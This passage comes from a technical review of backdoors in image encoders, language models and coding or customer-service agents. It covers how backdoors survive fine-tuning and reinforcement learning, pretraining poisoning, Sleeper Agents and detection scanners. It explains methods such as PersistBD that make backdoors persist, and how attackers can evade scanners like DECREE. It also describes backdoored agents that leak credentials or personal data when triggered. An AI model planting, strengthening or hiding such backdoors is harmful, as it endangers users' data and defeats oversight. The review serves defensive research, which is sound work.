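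More data makes removal easier, but a higher learning rate can partly make up for having less. Super-fine-tuning cut the blended backdoor's ASR to 4.4% with a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, but left it at 95.4% with a tenth. On CIFAR-100, where the backdoor also survived, raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%, but on CIFAR-10 the same change lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Data size may also help explain why LLaMA's rare-word backdoor survived full fine-tuning on product reviews but not on film reviews, since the film-review dataset, SST-2, is many times larger. But BERT shows the opposite pattern, so size can't be the whole explanation.

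Gentle fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even with plenty of clean data, because training hardly changes the weights when the loss on that data is small. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, cites measurements in which ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned image models on all the available clean data. For three of four attacks, the backdoor's loss stayed low throughout, meaning the model still responded to the trigger. Deliberately moving the weights away from their starting values helped remove the backdoors.

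Sha and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole image encoder cut BadEncoder's attack success rate on STL10 from 99.8% to 12.7% in one pass, and concluded that ordinary fine-tuning is enough for backdoored encoders. That conclusion does not hold for newer attacks such as TransTroj, which survived 20 such passes almost undamaged. Sha and colleagues also tested only image classifiers. A learning rate of 0.1 would probably ruin a language model, since Kurita and colleagues' spam filter failed to train at a far lower one.

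For language models, the results vary with the backdoor and the data. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed its backdoors, even though that data never contradicted the trigger. Its test for a working backdoor was strict, so a model that still reproduced the planted sequence imperfectly may have counted as backdoor-free. By contrast, Cui and colleagues found that adding clean examples of the attacked task restored P-Trojan to full strength. A higher learning rate has a further benefit when the user knows of one backdoor and trains specifically against it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), removing one backdoor from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also weakened others, and this effect grew steadily with the learning rate.

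### When the backdoor comes back

A low ASR after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone from the weights. Sha and colleagues cleaned a CIFAR-10 model until its ASR fell to 7.3%, then trained it on poisoned data again. Its ASR returned to 93.5% within two passes over the data, whereas a clean model needed seven to learn the same backdoor.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, using image models that five leading defences had cleaned. They retrained each model for five passes on 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor returned in all of them. ASR rose by an average of about 82 points after a defence that prunes neurons and 85 after one based on fine-tuning. The same retraining didn't produce the backdoor in models that had never had one, or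 in models that had earlier trained on real triggered images with correct labels. The latter result suggests that complete removal is possible but requires knowing the trigger.

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the weights from the backdoored model. The five defences stop soon after the attack success rate (ASR) falls, when a little training can still return the weights to the backdoored model. Training on the real trigger moves the weights further away.

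An ordinary user won't retrain a model on triggered images, so the test mainly measures what remains of the backdoor in the weights. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor in cleaned models without retraining them, using a small network trained to add faint changes to each image that imitate the effect of retraining. An early version also fooled clean models, much as adversarial examples do, so they added a term to the training loss to prevent that. The attacker still needs repeated access to the cleaned model, and the trigger alone no longer works.

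The table lists the main adaptation methods, from those that change the model least to those that change it most. The figures are for film reviews with the rare-word trigger unless the table lists another task.

| Regime | What the user changes | Evidence on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | The new output layer | BadEncoder kept an ASR of 98.6% to 99.7% on three image tasks (Jia and colleagues) |
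| Some layers frozen | The layers above the frozen ones | A latent face backdoor kept 100% inside the frozen part and fell to 0% when training reached earlier layers (Yao and colleagues) |
| Prompt tuning, P-tuning v1 | A few added vectors | 98.8% to 100% (Zhao and colleagues) |
| P-tuning v2 | More added parameters | 98.3% in BERT, 43.8% in RoBERTa (Zhao and colleagues) |
| LoRA | A low-rank correction | 99.7% to 100% (Zhao and colleagues) |
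| RoRA | A stronger low-rank correction | 2.3% to 7.5%, but 60.1% and 74.9% on CoLA with a fixed sentence (Luong and Chen) |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 13.8% to 77.6% in three models, 98.6% in Vicuna (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Full fine-tuning with high peaks in the learning rate | Every weight, by larger steps | About 8% for a blended image trigger, against 97.8% at an ordinary rate (Sha and colleagues) |

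## Survival through the later training of large language models

A company that builds an AI agent on somebody else's language model usually trains that model further in several stages, and a backdoor has to survive all of them. The makers of Cursor, a code editor, built their Composer 2 model from the published model Kimi K2.5 through more pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of it, but reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left.

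### Two stages of training in coding agents

The agents repair software by reading files, running commands and editing code. To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains a Qwen coding model on pairs of work records that are identical except for the trigger, a short comment in the code. The model learns to issue a command that leaks credentials when the comment is present, and to take the normal next step otherwise.

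The simulated developer then makes 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successful software repairs, followed by 150 reinforcement learning updates on a separate set of 1,600 tasks. The table gives the ASR after each stage, with the trigger either at a random point in the task or at the first possible point. PersistBD is the strengthened version of the backdoor. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs. The ordinary backdoor started with an ASR of 100% in all three models when the trigger was at a random point.

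| Model and backdoor | Random position, after fine-tuning → after reinforcement learning | First position, after fine-tuning → after reinforcement learning | Benchmark tasks solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 8% → 7% | 0% → 0% | 6.7% |
| 3B, PersistBD | 21% → 22% | 1% → 1% | 7.0% |
| 7B, ordinary | 20% → 20% | 2% → 2% | 9.0% |
| 7B, PersistBD | 74% → 76% | 34% → 42% | 9.0% |
| 30B, ordinary | 7% → 8% | 6% → 12% | 4.7% |
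| 30B, PersistBD | 37% → 36% | 34% → 33% | 5.3% |

With a target this specific, even 7% is good evidence that the trigger still works. The accuracy condition for survival is harder to check for the 7B model. The original model solved none of the benchmark tasks, so the backdoored one improved, but the study doesn't report how well a clean model would have done after the same two stages. The 30B model clearly fails the condition, because planting the backdoor had already removed most of its ability to solve these tasks and the later training didn't restore it.

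### Did reinforcement learning double the success rate?

Zhan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor, citing the rise from 6% to 12% in the 30B model. These are 6 and 12 successes in 100 trials each. If the two sets of trials were separate samples, the true rates could plausibly be 3% to 13% before reinforcement learning and 7% to 20% after. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

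However, the agents faced the same 100 inputs both times, so a better test counts how many results changed in each direction. The paper doesn't report which inputs changed. In the case most favourable to the claim, six inputs began to trigger the command and none stopped. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way about 3% of the time. In the least favourable case, 12 inputs began to trigger the command and the original six all stopped, and chance would produce an imbalance that large about 24% of the time.

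The table also contains twelve before-and-after comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 3% chance of a false alarm, almost a third of such studies would have at least one false alarm. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors.

An earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data overlapped slightly, provides better evidence. With the trigger at the first position, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%. Even under the least favourable pattern of changes, a rise that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But with the trigger at random positions, the same model's ASR rose only from 40% to 44%, and testing on 100 inputs can't establish whether a second training run would give the same result.

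### Why a task reward may leave a backdoor alone

The developer used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each task several times and learns from the differences between its attempts. A repair that works earns a reward of 1, an unsuccessful one earns partial credit for resembling the correct repair, and no repair earns 0. The method scores attempt i as

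A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The mean is 0.45, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely.

If no task contains the trigger, nothing prompts the model to leak credentials, so no attempt loses reward for leaking them. Training can still damage the backdoor by accident, when changes that improve the repairs also affect the weights the backdoor uses.

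Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent. Their backdoor makes the agent send a customer's personal data to an outside server. They applied GRPO directly to the poisoned model, on 200 shop tasks without the trigger, and rewarded only completed tasks. After three passes, the agent completed 45.3% of its test tasks, up from 35.4%, while its ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

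They add that a reward for the final outcome might leave this backdoor in place even if the trigger appeared in training, because the agent can leak the data and still finish the customer's request. The effect of such a reward depends on what the backdoor does. They also planted a backdoor in a web-browsing agent that diverts it to the attacker's website. The diversion worked 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, so a task reward would penalise this behaviour if the trigger appeared in training. A grader that checks every step might also detect the data leak, but only if the trigger appeared.

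The amount of change to the weights may explain the coding backdoor's survival better than the missing penalty does. The supervised fine-tuning data didn't contain the trigger either, yet fine-tuning cut the ASR by at least 80 points, so the missing penalty can't be the full explanation. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, reinforcement learning used a learning rate a hundred times lower than supervised fine-tuning and made a twentieth as many updates, so it probably changed the weights far less. A comparison in which both stages changed the weights by the same amount would show whether the reward itself makes any difference.

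### Separating strength from compatibility

Since the large loss came during supervised fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues used backdoor strength and gradient compatibility to explain survival through that stage. They define the two as

S = −log(L_P + ε) and C = (∇L_P · ∇L_FT) / ‖∇L_P‖

where S is strength, C is compatibility, L_P and L_FT are the backdoor's loss and the user's loss, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite.

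In the 7B model, PersistBD raised strength from 10.9 to 14.3 on a logarithmic scale, which means the backdoor's loss fell by a factor of about 30.

The two properties depend on the same weights, so an attacker can't simply change one and leave the other alone. The team trained two LoRA corrections for the same backdoored model. The first, Δ_s, lowers the backdoor's loss. The second, Δ_c, raises compatibility, with a penalty for changing the backdoor's loss. They then mixed the two in different amounts:

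θ(α, β) = θ_P + αΔ_s + βΔ_c

For each mixture, they measured strength (S) and compatibility (C), then fine-tuned the model on clean data at least twice. To study strength, they compared only mixtures with compatibility between −0.009 and 0.008. To study compatibility, they compared mixtures with strengths between 12.8 and 13.0, and separately those between 14.5 and 14.8. In these comparisons, as noted earlier, survival rose with strength and, less steadily, with compatibility.

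Compatibility barely varied when the team replaced Δ_c with random corrections of the same rank, so random corrections would not have worked for this test. The trained corrections covered a much wider range, from −0.50 to 0.78, but they could also have changed other properties that affect survival. The test therefore supports the two-factor explanation without proving that either factor is the cause.

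### PersistBD

PersistBD starts with a model that already has a backdoor and trains one more correction before release. The attacker minimises

λ₁ L_P(θ) + λ₂ L_FT(θ − hĝ) + λ₃ L_FT(θ)

where ĝ is the backdoor's gradient scaled to length 1, h is a small distance and the λs are weights. The attacker estimates L_FT from 1,200 clean records of other tasks. The first term strengthens the backdoor, and the third preserves normal work.

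The middle term measures the clean loss at a nearby point where the backdoor would be slightly stronger. If the clean loss is lower there, the same change in the weights helps both. To first order,

C ≈ (L_FT(θ) − L_FT(θ − hĝ)) / h

so if the clean loss is 0.500 at the current weights and 0.498 at a distance of 0.1, compatibility is about 0.02. Unlike RIPPLe's penalty, this term also favours agreement between the two gradients. The attacker can compute it without second derivatives.

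| Model | Strength, ordinary → PersistBD | Compatibility, ordinary → PersistBD | ASR after fine-tuning, ordinary → PersistBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% |
| 7B | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% |
| 30B | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% |

Strength and compatibility rose in every model, and so did survival. However, the 30B version of PersistBD scored highest on both properties, yet its attack success rate after fine-tuning was only half that of the 7B version. The two measures therefore seem useful for comparing variants of one model, but much less useful for comparing different models.

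All three terms are necessary. Without the strength term, the 7B backdoor's ASR after fine-tuning was 5%, lower than if the attacker had done nothing extra. Without the compatibility term or the term for normal work, the released model leaked credentials on most clean inputs, and fine-tuning removed the behaviour completely within one pass over the data.

A careful developer could detect even the full version before fine-tuning, when the 7B model issued the command on 5% of clean inputs. If each step carried that risk independently, an agent would attempt at least one leak in 64% of 20-step tasks. A developer who ran the downloaded model in a sealed test environment and logged its commands would have a good chance of seeing one. The agents tracked through reinforcement learning showed no false activations on 100 clean inputs, so this test works best before further training.

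Backdoors survive better when the attacker's data is closer to the developer's. In the earlier experiment with overlapping data, the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 44% in the 7B model and 55% in the 3B model after both stages, compared with 81% and 74% for PersistBD. The data used to plant the backdoor and the developer's data shared only two complete records, which seems too few for copying alone to explain these results. However, the two sets could also share tasks, which the stricter split prevented. With the same overlapping data, combining PersistBD with a trigger from P-Trojan's search gave an ASR of 100% after supervised fine-tuning.

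### How hard the developer trains

More clean training weakened the ordinary 7B backdoor further, and new records weakened it much more than repeated ones. Another 3,100 updates on the original 5,000 records lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. The team then started two separate runs from near the end of that one. The ASR stayed at 16% through 800 more updates on the same records, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new ones. This resembles the earlier result for BERT, where new reviews also weakened triggers much more than repeated ones.

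The comparison is flawed because the new records came from failed repairs and the team trained on them for longer. Training on 4,871 failures could also have made the agent worse at its job, and the team doesn't report whether it still worked well afterwards.

*Malice in Agentland* reports much worse results for clean fine-tuning as a defense. Boisvert and colleagues used shop tasks to plant a backdoor in a customer-service agent, then fine-tuned the agent on clean airline tasks and general examples of software use. The ASR stayed above 90% with up to 5,000 clean examples. With LoRA it was 100%, as expected from LoRA's poor record elsewhere.

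The training settings probably explain much of the disagreement with the coding study. The customer-service developer made at most about 310 updates and used a learning rate 50 times lower than the coding developer's. The studies also count success differently. Boisvert and colleagues check whether the agent leaks data at any point in a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues check a single response, so the customer-service agent may have several chances to leak data.

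Gentle training explains the web-browsing result less well than the airline result. In the web-browsing test, the attack success rate stayed at 100% after clean fine-tuning with a learning rate at least ten times higher than in the airline test. The fine-tuning data came from the same source that the attacker had used, which might even have helped the backdoor survive. P-Trojan kept its full strength when the user replayed clean examples of the attacked task, although its attacker had chosen the trigger to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning and the web-browsing attacker had not.

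### Backdoors from pretraining data

In the agent studies, the attacker trains the backdoor into a finished model. An attacker could instead put poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to include it in a pretraining set. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this kind of poisoning in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Then they applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

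The researchers planted three backdoors, each in a separate model. The first made the model produce gibberish, the second made it repeat its private instructions, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. They counted a backdoor as persistent if the finished model behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned model with the same training.

The gibberish backdoor survived best, and some models responded with nonsense to every triggered prompt. It still worked when the attacker had poisoned only 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens. The second backdoor also survived, and in models with more than a billion parameters, its trigger extracted more of the private instructions than a handwritten attack did from clean models. The third didn't measurably survive, since its trigger made models no more likely to give harmful answers.

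Safety training may oppose the third backdoor much more directly than the other two. Its trigger comes at the end of a harmful request, and safety training teaches the model to refuse such requests. The gradients for refusal should therefore conflict with those for compliance, even if the trigger never appears in training. Ordinary chat data is less likely to conflict with a backdoor that produces gibberish after a rare string.

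Another possible reason the third backdoor failed is that it was weak to begin with. Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure most of the attacks before the models had learned to chat, so they don't know how strong it was then. The trigger did change the finished models' answers, often into incoherent text. The researchers suggest that models with so little pretraining may not be capable enough to learn a coherent harmful answer.

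*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* measures how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. They scattered the poisoned documents throughout pretraining, so this result doesn't show that a backdoor survives a long period of clean training afterwards.

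Researchers planted a backdoor in Pythia-6.9B that switches the output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the attacker had mixed the poisoned data into the training data. With one mixture, it fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which of the two backdoors seems more persistent depends on when they are tested. Because they tried only three mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

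*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training. But Souly and colleagues say that they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and that earlier findings on this are inconclusive.

### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. According to Zhan and colleagues, its models wrote insecure code in response to a trigger and kept doing so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the behaviour increased slightly, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

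Zhang and colleagues contrast their failed harmful-request backdoor with this result, but the two experiments used different poisoning methods and targeted different behaviours. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which probably produces a stronger backdoor than poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly discourages compliance with them, but may have little effect on whether it writes insecure code when asked for ordinary software.

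The 2024 result therefore applies most directly to an attacker who controls the model's weights, and is weaker evidence about one who can only put text on the web.

### Larger and newer models

Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Later results don't show a consistent pattern. In the pretraining study, larger models were more vulnerable to attacks that extract their private instructions, but size didn't clearly affect the other attacks. In the coding study, the 7B model kept more of its backdoor than the 3B or 30B model when the trigger was at random positions, whether or not PersistBD was used. When the trigger was at the first position, the ordinary backdoor survived best in the 30B model. The 30B model comes from a newer generation than the other two, so size isn't the only difference.

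Boisvert and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found an attack success rate of 99.7% in the largest. They did no clean training afterward, so the test measures how well an attacker can plant a backdoor with a small amount of poisoned data, rather than whether it survives later training.

Some older attacks fail on newer models even before any later training. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues ran attacks from different papers under the same conditions. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on earlier models but were much less effective on modern open ones. BadEdit's reported ASR on Qwen2.5-1.5B is consistent with this, since it was about what a classifier that ignored the trigger might score.

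Researchers have also tested backdoors that an attacker plants in one language and triggers in another. Earlier work reported almost perfect transfer between languages in larger models, but in newer tests on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, transfer failed completely. The results don't contradict each other, because the models differed in size, but they show that a high attack success rate (ASR) on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another, even before fine-tuning.

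## Finding a backdoor in a model without task labels

Later training often leaves a backdoor in place, so users want to find it before adapting the model. The best-known scanners, such as Neural Cleanse, need a finished classifier because they look for a label that an unusually small patch can make the model predict. If nine labels each require a patch covering 20% of the image and the tenth requires only 3%, the tenth is probably the attacker's target. An encoder outputs a vector, so it has no labels for these scanners to test.

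The user could train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with an image encoder whose backdoor made triggered images encode like a picture of the digit 1 from a set of house numbers. Neural Cleanse, which flags models that score above 2, caught the backdoor in a house-number classifier (2.18) but missed it in an STL10 classifier (1.23) and a traffic-sign classifier (1.49). ABS, another scanner, missed it in the same two. The user would therefore have to guess the attacker's target and train a classifier that includes it.

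These failures are a little surprising, because a classifier should give nearly identical vectors the same label even if it lacks the target class. But Neural Cleanse's score measures how far one label stands out from the rest, and other labels may also have been easy to reach with a small patch. The test covered only one encoder. When the user matches CLIP's image vectors to captions, there is no trained classifier to scan.

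Another type of scanner learns from examples of clean and backdoored models. One such design needs 2,048 of each. According to Feng and colleagues, creating one backdoored encoder takes 48 hours, so creating the backdoored examples alone would take one machine about 11 years.

### DECREE

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, searches for a pattern that makes many different images produce nearly the same vector, whatever that vector is. On a clean encoder, adding a white square to 1,024 random images raised the average cosine similarity between their vectors only from 0.22 to 0.29. On an encoder with a backdoor triggered by that square, the similarity rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

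A large enough pattern will do this to any encoder, because images that it covers completely are identical. DECREE therefore looks for the smallest pattern that works. It adds the pattern to each image with a mask, as the latent backdoor does, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the colours to make the sum of the mask's entries as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99. (The paper prints the mask the other way round, which would reward covering the whole image and must be a slip.)

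DECREE then divides the size of the pattern by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the largest possible size is 3,072. When the trigger was a 10 by 10 white square, the recovered patterns had an average size of 114, or 0.037 of the maximum. The real square takes up 0.098, so the encoders had learned to respond to only part of it.

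The method found 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. It took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder in a timing test and didn't need the original pretraining data. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose backdoors targeted captions instead of a picture, which probably spreads the embeddings of triggered images over a wider area.

These results apply to strong backdoors with small, fixed triggers. For the attacks that used an image as the target, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%. In separate tests, DECREE missed an attack with an ASR below 10% and another whose trigger covered the whole image. TransTroj's faint pattern also covers the whole image, so DECREE might miss it too.

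An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep the vectors of triggered images apart. In one version, this raised the recovered pattern's size to 0.140, above the detection threshold, but cut the ASR from 99.7% to 69.9%. A milder version kept an ASR of 93.6%, but its pattern size was 0.084, so DECREE still detected it. Feng and colleagues conclude that evading DECREE weakens the attack too much. But an ASR of 70% is enough for many attacks, and a version with a pattern size just above the threshold would presumably have a higher ASR.

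Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that DECREE's patterns were good enough to detect a backdoor in an encoder but not to remove it (*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*).

### LMSanitator

Gradient descent can't search over words directly because it works by small changes, which are possible for a pixel's brightness but not for a word. Scanners for text therefore search over blends of words, but Wei and colleagues found that these searches rarely converge when the backdoor is task-agnostic. Their method, LMSanitator, searches for the attacker's target vector without having to identify the trigger.

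It inserts seven adjustable vectors at a random place among the embeddings of a clean text. These vectors don't have to match any real word. With the encoder's weights fixed, it adjusts them to minimise

−λ_D D(f(x ⊕ p), f(x)) − λ_div H − λ_P D(f(x ⊕ p), c)

where f is the encoder, x a clean text, p the inserted vectors and D the mean squared difference. The first term rewards a large change in the output. H is an entropy that is highest when all the texts in a batch produce the same output, so the second term rewards making them alike. In the third, c is a vector from an earlier search, and moving away from it helps the method find other planted vectors.

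LMSanitator runs 30 searches per model, each starting from different words. It discards a result if the inserted vectors contain values outside the range of the model's real embeddings, since extreme inputs can distort any model's output. It also discards a result if the outputs for a batch of texts aren't nearly identical, which it measures using entropy. For a batch of 32 texts, the highest possible entropy is ln 32, or about 3.466, and the default minimum is 3.446. LMSanitator flags the model if any result passes both checks.

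Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 480 clean and 480 backdoored versions of BERT and RoBERTa. It missed 40 of the backdoored models (8.3%) and flagged 29 clean ones (6.0%). Nearly all the misses involved NeuBA or the version of POR that plants its vector at every position. On the larger RoBERTa, it missed 24 of 60 models with one of these two backdoors, which suggests that the search gets harder as models grow.

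The results may also be somewhat optimistic. The team left out backdoored models whose training hadn't fully converged, and tuned the search on five models of each architecture that they had backdoored themselves. A user with an unfamiliar architecture would have to repeat this tuning or risk more errors. But the method also found 11 of the 12 vectors planted in two models that NeuBA's makers had published, using up to 1,000 searches per model.

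### Watching a prompt-tuned model

A user who still wants to use a flagged model can monitor it with LMSanitator. A triggered text's vector keeps its pattern of signs after prompt tuning, so the monitor compares the signs of each output vector with those of every known target vector and raises an alarm if more than 80% match. Clean texts usually match at fewer than 70% of positions and triggered ones at more than 90%.

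After an alarm, the monitor deletes one word at a time, then two neighbouring words, and so on, until the alarm stops. The model then classifies the remaining text. For clean inputs, the monitor only compares signs, which takes very little time.

Wei and colleagues tried this on 72 combinations of model, attack and task. The attack success rate fell below 5% in 50 of them but stayed above 15% in five, with a maximum of 37.1%. However, they gave the monitor any planted vectors that the search had missed, which a real user couldn't do. In a separate test, the search found 239 of 252 vectors, so most users would miss few or none. But each model had six triggers, and an attacker needs only one that works.

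### Scanners for models that write text

A model that writes text could produce any sentence, so a scanner can't try every possible target. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that looks for traces of the poisoned training data instead. They found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones. The models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, when given only the marker that opens a user's turn.

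The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, with different sampling settings, and picks out strings that recur. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The tokens of the question draw little information from the trigger's tokens, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner measures the last of these as

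(1 / (S log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

where b_t is token t of the normal answer, p_t gives the model's probabilities when the candidate is present, S is the number of tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a candidate that leaves every normal token with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.07. One that cuts the probability to 0.001 scores −0.67 and is much more suspicious. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

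The team tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The final step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs some knowledge of the target behaviour, although they describe the scanner as needing none. For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, it checks whether answers to different questions become similar, and for those that produce insecure code, it runs a program that finds vulnerabilities. A backdoor that does something else might need a different test. For example, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a test model that answers triggered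 questions normally but includes a remark about whales.

Two earlier scanners make stronger assumptions. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output and assumes that it is fixed, while ICLScan requires the user to know the harmful behaviour in advance. On backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Bullwinkel and colleagues report detection rates of 77% for BAIT, 42% for ICLScan and 83% for their own scanner. (BAIT's figure isn't possible with the 12 models listed, so the team may have tested it on a slightly different set.)

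Other work in 2026 does not need leaked training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* examines the weights without running the model. In two small models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker added a training penalty on the mark that the trigger leaves in the weights, the token still ranked first in some part of the weights, but no longer in the overall ranking.

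*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for phrases related to the trigger. One published Llama-2-7B model has a backdoor triggered by the word "deployment" between two marks. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", though none of them set off the backdoor. Finding related phrases could still help if an attacker trains the model to ignore everything except the exact trigger, a tactic that Bullwinkel and colleagues say might get around their scanner.

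### What a negative result means

If a scan finds nothing, the model is less likely to contain the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. The result is weak evidence about other kinds.

| Method | What it assumes about the backdoor | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | A small, fixed patch gives all images nearly the same vector | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |
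| LMSanitator | A trigger gives all texts nearly the same vector | 440 of 480 | 29 of 480 |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model memorised a fixed trigger during supervised fine-tuning | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and warns that it may miss some backdoors, such as those publishers plant to identify their own models. A search for recurring strings also cannot find a trigger based on the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor*.

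*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in AI agents that activates when the system's instructions contain a 2026 date. Microsoft's scanner recovered a trigger that named the current year, so it might also recover an ordinary date. But the SilentCall backdoor leaves the conversation unchanged and adds one call to a software tool that sends data out. A test that looks for large changes in the model's answers could easily miss that call.

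It is also unclear whether the scanner works on backdoors from pretraining, because its tests covered only backdoors from fine-tuning. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model in which a nine-token Latin phrase, planted during pretraining, switches the output from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal stayed separate from the model's ordinary representation of language, so a scanner looking for signs of French in those layers would find none.

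A negative result also applies only to the weights that were scanned. Fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor, so the user should scan the adapted model as well. If the adapted model is a classifier, it has task labels, so the user can also run scanners that need them, such as Neural Cleanse.

### False alarms across many checkpoints

When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly clean models. In a hypothetical example, a model-sharing site scans 10,000 checkpoints, 10 of which have backdoors. The scanner finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models, so it flags 9 models with backdoors and about 200 without.

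| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All checkpoints | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 flagged models, or about 4%, have a backdoor. If the site deleted every flagged model, it would remove about 22 clean models for each backdoored one. Among the unflagged models, one in 9,791 has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before screening, but only if the 90% detection rate holds for the backdoors that attackers actually use.

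The same alarm is much more likely to be correct when the user already has reason to suspect the model. If one in ten models from a publisher had a backdoor, about 83% of the scanner's alarms on that publisher's models would be correct.

For half of the site's alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is that low, a tester would need to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's result of no false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%.

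A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Microsoft's scanner produces a candidate trigger, which the site can try on new questions. If the model gives the same strange answer to all of them, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. DECREE's alarms are harder to confirm because the pattern it recovers may not resemble the real trigger, and the site doesn't know which class the attacker chose.

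## Removing a backdoor before the model is used

A suspect model may still be the best one available, so some users will want to clean it before they rely on it. Purification means changing the model's weights to remove any backdoor while keeping its useful abilities. LMSanitator's monitor instead leaves the weights unchanged and has to run for as long as the model is in use.

The choice of method depends on what the user already trusts. Someone with the official weights of the same model can use them to replace many of the suspect weights. Someone with clean data can fine-tune the suspect model (plainly or with RoRA), prune it, or train a new model to imitate it. Someone with similar models from independent publishers can average them with the suspect model. Users with none of these have the fewest options.

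### Mixing in the official weights

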